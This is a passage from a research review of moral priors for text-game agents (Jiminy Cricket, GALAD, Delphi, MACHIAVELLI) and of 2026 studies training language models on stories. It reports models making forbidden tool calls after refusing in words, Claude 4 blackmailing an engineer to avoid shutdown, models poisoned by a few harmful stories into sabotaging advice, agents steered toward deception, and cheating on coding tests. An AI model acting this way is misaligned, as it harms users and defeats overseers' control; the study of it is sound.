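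They then trained four small models to reverse their answers to only one kind of question. The answers to the other kind changed much less, and a substantial share of those that changed did so in the wrong direction. These "deeds" are still multiple-choice answers, and the models are old, so the study is better evidence of how narrowly such training can work than of what current agents do.

More recent tests give models actual tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that all six frontier models it tested sometimes refused a harmful request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. In one case, a model said it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried and exported restricted clinical data.

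Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with tools for jobs such as wiring money or changing a student's grade. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The versions with tools also named the tools explicitly, so the change in wording may account for some of the gap. Adding a safety reminder to the model's instructions cut Gemma's rate from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only fell from 63% to 39%.

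They also looked for a pattern of activity inside the models associated with refusing. It was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its chat level prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly because the model called no tool and only rarely because it made a safer call. Similarly, Command R had the lowest rate of unsafe calls, but it used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

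## Broader moral-judgment models in long text adventures

By 2021, researchers had much larger collections of moral judgments to work with than a comic strip. GG, the classifier that guided the superhero and the post office clerk, had learned its norms from about 700 sentences. Later models learned from thousands of labeled examples, and then from 1.7 million, only a small share of which came from stories. The test worlds also grew. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) count 1,838 locations in their collection of games, compared with 12 in the three games that Al Nahian's team had written.

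Nobody in this line of work ran GG in the new games, so the results don't show how much a broader prior improves on one learned from the comic strip.

### Twenty-five annotated adventures

Jiminy Cricket consists of 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s, including *Zork* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Each takes a person several hours to finish. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months going through more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking the lines where something morally significant happens. The games can therefore output an action's moral label as soon as the agent takes the action.

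A label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. An action counts as bad if anything about it is bad, even when the good outweighs the bad, so breaking into a house to save someone's life would still count as trespassing.

The games' scores are a poor guide to moral conduct. An agent can earn points for killing a lizard gruesomely and get none for helping an old man. In walkthroughs by expert players, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

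### A penalty for flagged commands

A player can type anything, so the agent needs a source of sensible commands. Hendrycks and colleagues used an existing agent called CALM, in which a GPT-2 model trained on transcripts of other text games proposes commands. Q-learning then estimates the future reward expected from each one.

Their prior is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which they fine-tuned on ETHICS, a set of short scenarios with moral labels. It reads each command with "I" in front, as in "I kill lizard.", and returns an immorality score $f(a)$. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the agent subtracts a penalty $\gamma$ from its estimate:

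$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(a) > \tau\big]$$

Here $c$ is the context, $a$ is the command, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The team set $\gamma$ to 10 and $\tau$ to 0.39, and called the resulting agent CMPS.

In an invented example, the agent values killing the lizard at 3 and walking north at 1. It turns these values into probabilities and kills the lizard 88% of the time. If RoBERTa scores the killing at 0.6, its value drops to -7 and the agent chooses it about 0.03% of the time. If the score is 0.38, the value stays at 3.

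Subtraction lowers an action's rank whatever the sign of its value, unlike the multiplication in GG-shaped. But the rule doesn't reward kindness, so a clerk who followed it would still ignore his customers.

The threshold was important. When the team subtracted 10 times the score itself, two harmless commands with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 ended up one point apart. Agents trained this way did more harm than CMPS agents and made less progress.

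RoBERTa doesn't judge these commands very reliably. Given one immoral command and one other command from the games, it scores the immoral one higher 72.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Like GG, it also scores each command without its context. The team chose the threshold so that RoBERTa would flag 10% of the commands not labeled immoral in the games. Choosing it this way required the games' own labels, so this isn't quite zero-shot transfer.

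### Less harm, but hardly any progress

Hendrycks and colleagues started each agent at five points in every game, from the opening to 80% of the way through a walkthrough. Each episode lasts at most 100 actions, fewer than the walkthroughs take. The harm score adds up the seriousness of everything bad the agent does to others in an episode. Completion is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns.

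| Agent | Harm score | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among proposals | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM, no prior | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| CMPS | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| CALM, ETHICS prior lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| CALM, penalty from the games' true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| CALM, true labels lower the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

CMPS did 39% less harm than CALM. The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its tables. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the reduction, and average harm in the other 23 fell by about a quarter. CALM's harm score was higher in *Starcross* than in any other game, and it earned no points there, so the prior was mostly preventing harm that earned nothing.

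Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the prior improves behavior without sacrificing performance. That is true of the scores they measured, but the agents earned less than 4% of the available points, and an agent that makes so little progress seldom has to choose between progress and good behavior. The expert walkthroughs have a harm score of 14.12 even though they include few unnecessary immoral actions. An agent good enough to finish these games would face that choice far more often, and a penalty of 10 might well keep it from finishing.

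Policy shaping worked better than reward shaping with both sources of advice. Reward shaping subtracted 0.5 points after each immoral action, and the agent could accept that loss in exchange for a larger reward, much as the medicine thief accepts a small fine. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that reward shaping has the advantage of being able to take an action's consequences into account. With policy shaping, a command such as "open valve" has to be judged before its effects are known.

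### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

The next prior was Delphi, a model trained to predict people's moral judgments of everyday situations. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), all of them come from existing datasets, with the crowdworkers' verdicts unchanged. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that about 1.5 million come from Social Chemistry (a collection of judgments on everyday situations), 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from a dataset on social bias and 21,000 from ETHICS. Moral Stories, the only one of these sources written as stories, supplies about one judgment in twelve, so Delphi is only loosely a prior learned from narrative.

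Delphi can take some context into account. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On judgments held back from training, it matched the crowdworkers 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 given no examples. Delphi was trained on answers from the same datasets, which gave it an advantage like the one BERT had over people on the comic strip. It reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 2,000 examples.

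Delphi's training judgments come mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States. It classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, though many people there find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues also gave it about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, and its answers disagreed with 1.3% of them. The rate was 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, such as poor or homeless people. Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the overall rate to 0.2%, so some of the errors may come from treating statements about the rights people should have as statements about the rights they have in practice.

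Delphi's creators present it as a description of what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a model that produces moral judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. This objection clearly applies once Delphi's scores determine what an agent learns to do, whether or not it is a fair criticism of a research demonstration.

### Teaching the agent what to propose

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used Delphi in this way in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*. With 11 billion parameters, Delphi was too slow to consult at every step of a game. They therefore used it only before play began, to train a model about a hundredth of its size for their agent, GALAD.

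The small model is a GPT-2 that proposes commands, as in CALM. It learns from about 690,000 pairs of a context and a command, taken from people's transcripts of over 500 games and from expert play of 31 more. None of these games are in Jiminy Cricket. Delphi reads each pair and estimates the probability that the command is good, neutral or bad in that context. GPT-2 then trains on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad})\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$$

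where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the recorded command and $\lambda$ is a constant. A command that Delphi considers 90% likely to be bad gets a tenth of the full weight, and one at 10% gets nine tenths. This avoids the puzzle in Peng and colleagues' formula, because the model simply imitates harmful commands less.

The model still imitates commands that Delphi judges to be bad a little, because their weight is never negative. Suppose players in some situation attack a troll 80% of the time and talk to it 20% of the time, and Delphi gives attacking a 90% chance of being bad and talking a 10% chance. The weights are then 0.1 for attacking and 0.9 for talking. The loss is lowest when the model proposes each command in proportion to its frequency times its weight, which is 0.08 for attacking and 0.18 for talking. The model therefore proposes an attack 31% of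 the time instead of 80%.

During play, the small model generates 40 commands at each step, and Q-learning chooses among them using only the game's reward. A harmful command that earns reward can therefore be chosen even if it appears only once. If the model proposed a particular harmful command 5% of the time and the 40 samples were independent, that command would be on the list in 87% of cases. GALAD's sampling method discards the least likely words, which should remove some rare proposals. Even so, the prior mainly helps when it makes harmful commands rare enough to drop off the list.

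### What the 25% and the 4% refer to

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested GALAD on Jiminy Cricket, running each experiment five times. They calculated harm scores without considering how serious each action was, so the scores are lower than those in the earlier table.

| Agent | Harm score | Completion | Harm per point of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM, no prior | 2.35 | 3.48% | 0.68 |
| CMPS | 1.48 | 3.39% | 0.44 |
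| CMPS with GALAD's transcripts | 2.16 | 3.62% | 0.60 |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% | 0.33 |
| GALAD plus policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54% | 0.38 |
| GALAD plus reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45% | 0.63 |
| GALAD with Delphi's verdicts reversed | 2.20 | 3.49% | 0.63 |
| GALAD plus the games' true labels | 0.45 | 3.52% | 0.13 |

The abstract reports 25% less harmful behavior and 4% better task performance, but the two figures come from comparisons with different agents. The 25% is the drop in harm per point of completion relative to CMPS, from 0.44 to 0.33. The 4% is a gain of 0.14 percentage points in completion over CMPS with GALAD's transcripts. Compared with CMPS alone, GALAD did 15% less total harm and completed 11% more. Compared with CMPS with the same transcripts, it did 42% less harm and completed 4% more, which is probably the better test of what Delphi contributed.

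GALAD's gain over CMPS is also uneven. GALAD did less harm in 12 games, more in 12 and the same in one. *Suspended*, *Deadline* and *Zork I* account for nearly all of the average difference. The average may be statistically reliable over these 25 games, but it gives little reason to expect GALAD to behave better than CMPS in another game.

CMPS did 46% more harm when its proposals came from the larger set of transcripts. Ammanabrolu's team infer that this data skews agents toward harmful actions. Transcripts of people playing adventure games are a kind of story, and they count against Riedl's hope that the behavior common in a culture's stories would be behavior the culture cherishes, because players of these games break into houses and take what they find.

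Adding a second prior during play didn't help GALAD. Policy shaping with a smaller Delphi slightly increased harm, and reward shaping cut completion by a third. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that such methods make the task and the norms compete during learning, so it is easier to decide beforehand which actions the agent will consider. Reversing Delphi's verdicts raised harm by 75% and slightly lowered completion. They conclude from this that good conduct and success don't always conflict. The result shows that harmful proposals give no general advantage in the small part of each game that these agents reach.

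### Do people agree with the labels?

All of these harm scores depend on the labels in the source code. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the labels by having two annotators label the same 42 scenarios. The annotators agreed on the broad category every time and on the exact degree 95% of the time. Because both worked from the same list of examples, their agreement shows that the scheme is easy to apply consistently, but it doesn't show that other people would agree with the labels.

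In the more informative check, Ammanabrolu's team showed 71 crowdworkers 210 labeled situations, each with the 15 turns that led up to it. Five crowdworkers saw each situation.

| Workers' judgment | Share |
|---|---|
| The situation is morally significant at all | 81% |
| Same as the game on good or bad | 67% |
| Same on good or bad and on who is affected | 50% |
| Same on good or bad, who is affected and how serious it is | 24% |

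The workers didn't agree very well with one another either. Two workers agreed on good or bad 83% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, was only 0.30. For the full label it was 0.17.

Part of the mismatch arises because the source code labels record whether an action is bad in some respect, while the workers judged the action in context, for example killing a bear that is attacking a child. If the 67% is a share of all 210 situations, the workers agreed with the game's labels in about 83% of the situations they found morally significant. The labels would then be about as typical as any one worker's judgments.

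This much disagreement could erase small differences between agents, but probably not large ones. If workers accepted 67% of the harm labels for every agent, all the scores would shrink in proportion, and GALAD would still do 15% less harm than CMPS. But if they accepted 62% of the labels for CMPS and 73% for GALAD, both agents would score about 0.92. Acceptance rates could differ that much because the two agents do different kinds of harm. Erasing the 37% drop from CALM to CMPS would require acceptance rates of something like 50% for CALM and 79% for CMPS, which is much less likely.

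The check also couldn't reveal harm that the students had missed, because workers saw only situations that already had a label. The actions came from expert play, in which a theft usually serves a purpose, so people might be harsher on an agent that smashes things at random.

Ammanabrolu's team responded by dropping seriousness from their main scores. When they included it, GALAD caused 16% less total harm than CMPS, almost the same advantage as without it.

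### Scoring more than a single action

Later work on Jiminy Cricket tries to give the agent more than one fixed score per action. *Stay Moral and Explore*, by Shi and colleagues, combines a task policy with a separate moral policy and trains the agent to imitate the better parts of its own past play. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues consider language models' moral judgments unreliable across contexts and add a small amount of human feedback. In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) object that a fixed score for each action ignores the moral value of the situations the action leads to. For example, an agent that may never trespass can't enter a locked house to rescue someone.

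Sagar's *Patronus* replaces the single score with five, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These categories come from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of people's moral intuitions. A designer can weight the scores to suit different people. In tests on five of the games, the agent completed 6.3% with 0.03 bad acts per point of completion. CALM completed 6.6% with 0.09, and CMPS 5.0% with 0.10, so the ETHICS prior no longer helped.

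That rerun is weaker evidence against CMPS than it appears. In Hendrycks and colleagues' own results, CMPS caused only 16% less harm than CALM on the same five games, so the prior had never helped much there. The comparison with the five-part agent is also unfair. A language model derived that agent's scores from the games' existing annotations, and Sagar used those scores both to steer the agent and to grade it, whereas CMPS used an outside prior.

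The language model gave very similar labels on three separate runs, yet Sagar completely disagreed with its labels for 19% of a sample of 150. In *Enchanter*, the model credited the agent with care whenever the game stopped the agent from walking into danger. One version of the agent was stopped this way often enough to get the highest care score of all.

### MACHIAVELLI and classifiers trained on other games

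MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, contains 134 games and more than 572,000 scenes. The agent picks each action from a short list, as in a choose-your-own-adventure book, so it doesn't need a model to propose commands. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) recommends games of this kind because an agent moving around a grid can face only narrow ethical questions. MACHIAVELLI's labels cover 13 kinds of violation, such as lying, spying and breaking promises, as well as harm to other characters' well-being and the power the player gains.

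Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents in these games with classifiers trained on labeled scenes from other games in the collection. Because those scenes are fiction, the classifiers are closer than Delphi to the original idea of learning norms from stories. The team left out scenes whose labels the crowdworkers couldn't agree on, as Frazier and colleagues had done with *Plotto*.

The classifiers average 89% accuracy, but they have a weakness like the one on *Plotto*. Killing occurs in roughly 1% of choices or fewer, so a classifier that never flagged it would be about 99% accurate. The actual killing classifier catches 94% of killings, but its published scores imply that only about 11% of the choices it flags involve killing. The equivalent share for stealing is about 6%. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider a missed violation worse.

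False alarms probably explain little of the steep fall in game score. An agent that used the true labels to avoid violations, with no regard for points, scored 13.1, only slightly more than the 11.9 scored by an agent that relied entirely on the classifiers. Even when the classifiers had only a fifth of the weight, the score dropped from 29.7 to 19.2.

Mujtaba and colleagues also used the same control in reverse, steering an agent trained with an artificial conscience toward deception. On the scale where random play scores 100, its deception score rose from 98 to 162, above the 142 of an agent trained without a conscience. This closely resembles the label swap that Frazier and colleagues had warned about. Mujtaba and colleagues present this ability to reverse the steering as useful flexibility when earlier training instilled the wrong values.

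Steering against one violation can also encourage another. In these games, killing and physical harm tend to decrease together, but deception and spying often increase when they do. The team attributes this to the many scenes that offer a lie as the alternative to a killing. A classifier that only sorts actions into normative and non-normative, as GG does, would reject both options and leave the agent to choose by score.

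## Training language models directly on stories

Quixote turned stories into a tree of events, Story Shaping turned a story into triples, and researchers trained a classifier on the comic strip. When the agent is a language model, developers can skip the conversion and train it on the text of the stories. Ordinary training makes each next word of the story a little more probable, and nobody scores the characters' conduct. The model may still start to behave like the characters it has learned to write about. In 2026 several groups tested how strong this effect is.

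The older methods need less text but more preparation, such as a list of the agent's possible actions or a label for every sentence. Direct training needs neither, but it takes thousands of stories, which another language model usually writes, and the developer must be able to change the weights of the model that acts. (The GPT-2 experiment of 2020 changed a language model's weights too, but there a classifier decided which sentences to penalize.)

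The effects of training a language model directly on stories can show up in any conversation or task, including ones unlike the stories. They are also harder to control, because a designer can turn down or replace a separate classifier but can't do the same with a habit the model has picked up from its training text.

Developers can add stories at different stages of training. In *pretraining*, the long first stage, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of general text. *Midtraining* comes near or after the end of pretraining and uses a smaller, selected set of documents. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant through example conversations and reinforcement learning.

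### Bad advice after an insult

Each story in *Story Imprinting* has two human characters and no AI. One character wants advice on something ordinary, like a trip or a household project, and the other can give it. The language model Kimi-K2 wrote the dialogue and then added narration around it. In most stories, both characters stay polite and the advice is good. In the others, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

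The researchers made three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 or 2,000 harmful stories, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each set four times. In every training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with one. The harmful examples therefore trained the model to write about someone giving a user bad advice, but not to give a user such advice itself.

For the test, a second model played a user who needed help with one of twelve new problems, such as adjusting an insulin dose or dealing with a circuit breaker that keeps tripping. The user either stayed polite for all five turns or insulted the assistant once. The model playing the user didn't know what the researchers were looking for, so it had no reason to coax out bad advice. A third model then graded each conversation. With a rude user, the rates of harmful advice were as follows:

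| Fine-tuning | GPT-4.1 | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 6,000 stories, none harmful | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 6,000 stories, 100 harmful | 16% | 18.6% |
| 6,000 stories, 2,000 harmful | at least 27.5% | 59.9% |

The last GPT-4.1 figure counts only severe cases. With a polite user, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 100 harmful stories never gave harmful advice, and the Kimi rates stayed low. The problems were more serious than anything in the stories, which included no medical, financial or coding advice.

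The 16% may overstate how much of this is sabotage. A rude user might seem to be rejecting the safe advice, and an overly agreeable model might then withdraw it. Kimi did this even without any harmful stories in its training. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test with fixed messages, in which the insult has nothing to do with the advice. In one case, the user mentions that naproxen once caused hives and wheezing, later insults the assistant's writing style, and then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Ibuprofen is related to naproxen and could set off the same reaction.

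After the insult, the GPT-4.1 model trained on 2,000 harmful stories recommended the dangerous option between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, depending on the problem. The rate for the model trained on 100 stayed near zero, so for GPT-4.1, the finding that under 2% of the stories is enough depends on the looser test. Kimi's results support the finding somewhat better, with rates of 3.2% to 21.5% after training on 100 harmful stories. But on the ibuprofen question, a Kimi model trained on no harmful stories gave rude users the dangerous answer 12.6% of the time.

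The small share of harmful stories is also less surprising than it seems, because they were the training set's only examples of how a helper responds to an insult, and in every one the helper retaliated. A whole culture's fiction would presumably include many characters who take an insult well, but the experiment doesn't test whether they would outweigh those who retaliate.

### A dislike that nobody mentions

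In another experiment from the same paper, the helper's advice is always good and only the narration varies. The helper works on a spreadsheet or comforts someone through a loss, and the narrator hints at which task the helper prefers. In one story, the helper's fingers pause over the keyboard at the mention of a spreadsheet range, but the helper then gives clear instructions. Two other models flagged any stories in which the narrator named a preference, and the researchers removed them.

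Researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of each kind and then asked it which of two tasks it would rather do. The choice was either between two types of task from the stories or between two new types, logic puzzles and finding comforting books or films.

| Stories | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic over comforting media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
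| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The liking spread to the new tasks much more than the dislike did. Compared with neutral stories, the liking changed how often the model chose logic puzzles by 25 points, and the dislike by only 4. A version with Latin and botany gave similar results. The two kinds of story also had different effects on GPT-4.1, which chose spreadsheets 67% of the time after the liking stories and 19% after the disliking ones. But the original model chose spreadsheets only 24% of the time, and even neutral stories lowered that, so the gap between liking and disliking is better evidence than either figure's distance from the original model.

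All of these are stated choices. In the test, the model answers A or B and has no spreadsheet to work on, so the results don't show whether a model that "dislikes" spreadsheets would avoid them or do them badly.

Frazier and colleagues' classifier needed labels because stories can leave norms unstated, and this result is relevant to that problem. A language model that can pick up an attitude from a description of someone pausing over a keyboard might also pick up unstated disapproval, though the experiment covered only likes and dislikes.

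### The affinity effect

Most stories contain several characters, and a model can't learn to behave like all of them. To find out which ones influence the model, the researchers gave each type of character a different odd habit. When told not to do something, a polite, helpful character starts talking about bees, while a dismissive character starts talking about crows. They trained Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about each type, then told the assistant not to do something and checked which animal it mentioned. They also trained models with the animals swapped, in case bees are easier to learn.

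The assistant took up the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10% of the time. The researchers call this the *affinity effect*, meaning that the assistant picks up more habits from characters who resemble it. The gap was smallest, about 30% to 20%, when the other character was equally polite but asked for help instead of giving it.

The explanation they offer concerns the model's internal state. Let $L_T(x)$ be that state just after a trigger $T$, such as the instruction not to do something, has appeared in a text $x$. The stories teach the model to follow this state with a behavior $B$:

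$$L_T(\text{story}) \to B$$

If $L_T(\text{chat})$ is similar enough to $L_T(\text{story})$, the model will produce $B$ in a chat too. The researchers don't specify how to measure the similarity, so the explanation risks being circular, but they did test one prediction. They trained Kimi on stories with an ordinary helper and a sarcastic one who uses numbered lists and ends every reply in French. They then used system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, to give the assistant the sarcastic helper's features one at a time. The assistant mostly showed more of his habit as it gained more of his features, and his habit was dominant once it had two of the three.

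When the researchers used system prompts to tell models trained on the earlier pairs to be dismissive or sarcastic, the assistant switched to the matching character's habit. Training on good and bad characters together therefore carried a risk, because the model retained the bad characters' habits and could adopt them under any similar persona.

It can be hard to guess which features of a character will lead a model to imitate it. In one set of stories, apart from their habits, the helpers differed only in the university named on a sweatshirt, a mug or a similar object. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of helpers from universities such as Yale and Cambridge 49.6% of the time, and that of helpers from less prestigious universities 21.7% of the time. University names also shifted its stated moral priorities. When the characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, GPT-4.1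 gave future-focused answers 54.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

The affinity effect depends on how closely a character resembles the assistant, whereas Riedl's 2016 account would make protagonists the obvious characters for an agent to learn from. A dismissive helper has the same role in his stories as a polite one has in hers, so prominence can't explain why the assistant learned so much less from him. None of the experiments varied prominence alone, and heroes may well have some extra influence. But if resemblance matters most, a courteous, knowledgeable adviser with one bad habit may be more of a problem than a villain.

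Real training dilutes stories with a great deal of other text. Simple triggered habits persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat data. In the affinity experiments, however, transfer in a model without post-training was substantially weaker when the stories were mixed with text like that used in pretraining.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic has used stories to improve its own models. In a 2025 test, Claude 4 models acting as a company's email agent sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that when the model was given tools and put in a dramatic situation, it treated the prompt as the opening of a story and did what AIs in science fiction often do. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the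 AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account.

Part of their remedy was to train a model on more fiction before the chat stage. They generated stories about an AI that lives up to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the AI's thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism. Adding about 12,000 such stories to a set of documents about the constitution cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Training on a large set of both kinds of text lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

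The 19% thus came from the stories and documents together. Kutasov and colleagues also don't know which feature of the stories contributed to this result, and they say any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have been enough.

They suspect that reasons matter. In a separate experiment, training on transcripts of an assistant that declined temptations much like those in the tests lowered average misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Narration can supply such reasons, unlike the labels on *Goofus & Gallant*. But stories are not clearly the best way to supply them, since a small set of chats in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas lowered the rate to about 1%.

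In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of the pretraining text consisted of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well, written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (deceptive or power-seeking, for example).

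| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and a larger effect than removing most of the existing discussion of AI. But most of these targeted documents are not stories. Tice and colleagues also rewrote public-domain fiction to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn, and generated nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both sets of stories worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers point out that fiction is mostly plot and scenery, and that the targeted documents closely resembled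 the test questions.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results, possibly because the models and tests differ. Another possible reason is that the good AI in Tice's stories was often a supporting character, while Anthropic's stories follow the AI's own thoughts. If that matters, Riedl's interest in protagonists would be better justified than the affinity experiments alone suggest.

### From answers to actions

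Most of these tests measured what a model said. *Story Imprinting* graded advice in conversations and asked about preferences, and Tice and colleagues used multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's blackmail test comes closer to measuring actions because the model reads a company's email and decides what to send, although the company is fictional.

The most direct test of whether a model's answers carry over to its actions had discouraging results. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI trained two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice's documents, one on documents about well-behaved AIs and the other on documents about misbehaving ones. A third copy skipped this step. All three then received reasoning training, with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training.

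On Tice's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In chat tests that covered deception and harmful advice, the copy trained on text about good AIs and the copy trained on text about bad ones scored about the same on most measures, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. The last tests had the models carry out tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies didn't differ significantly.

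Good and bad examples had similar effects, which would be unexpected if the model simply imitated the characters it read about. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model, regardless of how the AI in them behaved. The experiment used a few hundred million words of one kind of document, so it doesn't contradict the results from Anthropic's stories. But it shows that a large improvement on two-option questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it uses tools.

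### What later training leaves in place

In Tice's experiment, much of the effect of adding stories early lasted through later training. After post-training on example conversations and preferences, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model pretrained on examples of well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. Oddly, the model pretrained on examples of misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one, at 21%. When the same bad examples came only at the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time, even after post-training.

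The best time to add the good examples is unclear. Tice's models kept most of the benefit even when the documents were added late. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found otherwise with a different kind of text. Into about a tenth of the pretraining documents, they inserted short first-person comments in which the future assistant reacts to what it has just read in light of a constitution. Models trained on these comments from the start made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments. Models that were given the comments only at the end of pretraining did not improve in this way, although they resisted attempts to talk them into harmful requests at least as well. The comments aren't stories, and the dilemmas again offered two choices. But the advantage of starting early grew from about 4 points in a smaller model to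 19 in a larger one with more training, so starting early may matter more at the scale of commercial models.

Anthropic found in an experiment that its gains survived reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues credit both the constitution documents and the stories with lasting effects. However, they describe the models in that experiment as trained on the constitution documents, which they treat separately from the stories, so the evidence that stories alone have lasting effects is weaker.

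Values learned from documents can also fade quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 invented reports and policy papers that treat animal welfare as part of good practice. The model scored 77% on written answers to 26 questions about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The comparison favors the documents because they contained about 27 times as much relevant text. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 further training examples unrelated to animals.

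In the most demanding test of this kind, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) midtrained a model on documents about dispatchers at an invented shipping business. The dispatchers follow a charter of fair-trading rules, even when another crew would be cheaper. The paper then fine-tuned the model on decisions in which the charter and profit favored the same crew, so the examples didn't reveal which to follow. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This confirms a claim that Baines and colleagues trace to *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li et al., 2026), which used documents about a developer's rules to shape what a model learns from ambiguous examples.

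Baines's team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The rate fell from 90% to 13%, so a few dozen pages of contrary examples were enough to override the documents, which totaled 190 million tokens (words or parts of words).

The documents also had only a partial effect when no later example contradicted them. The charter has seven clauses, and in another version the fine-tuning examples demonstrated just five of them. The largest model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never seen the charter. When reinforcement learning replaced the example decisions, the charter's influence nearly disappeared in a model that answered without reasoning first. Models that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

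When asked about the charter, the model fine-tuned on the 164 contrary examples recited and endorsed it about as readily as the model that still obeyed it, so ordinary conversation would not have revealed the problem.
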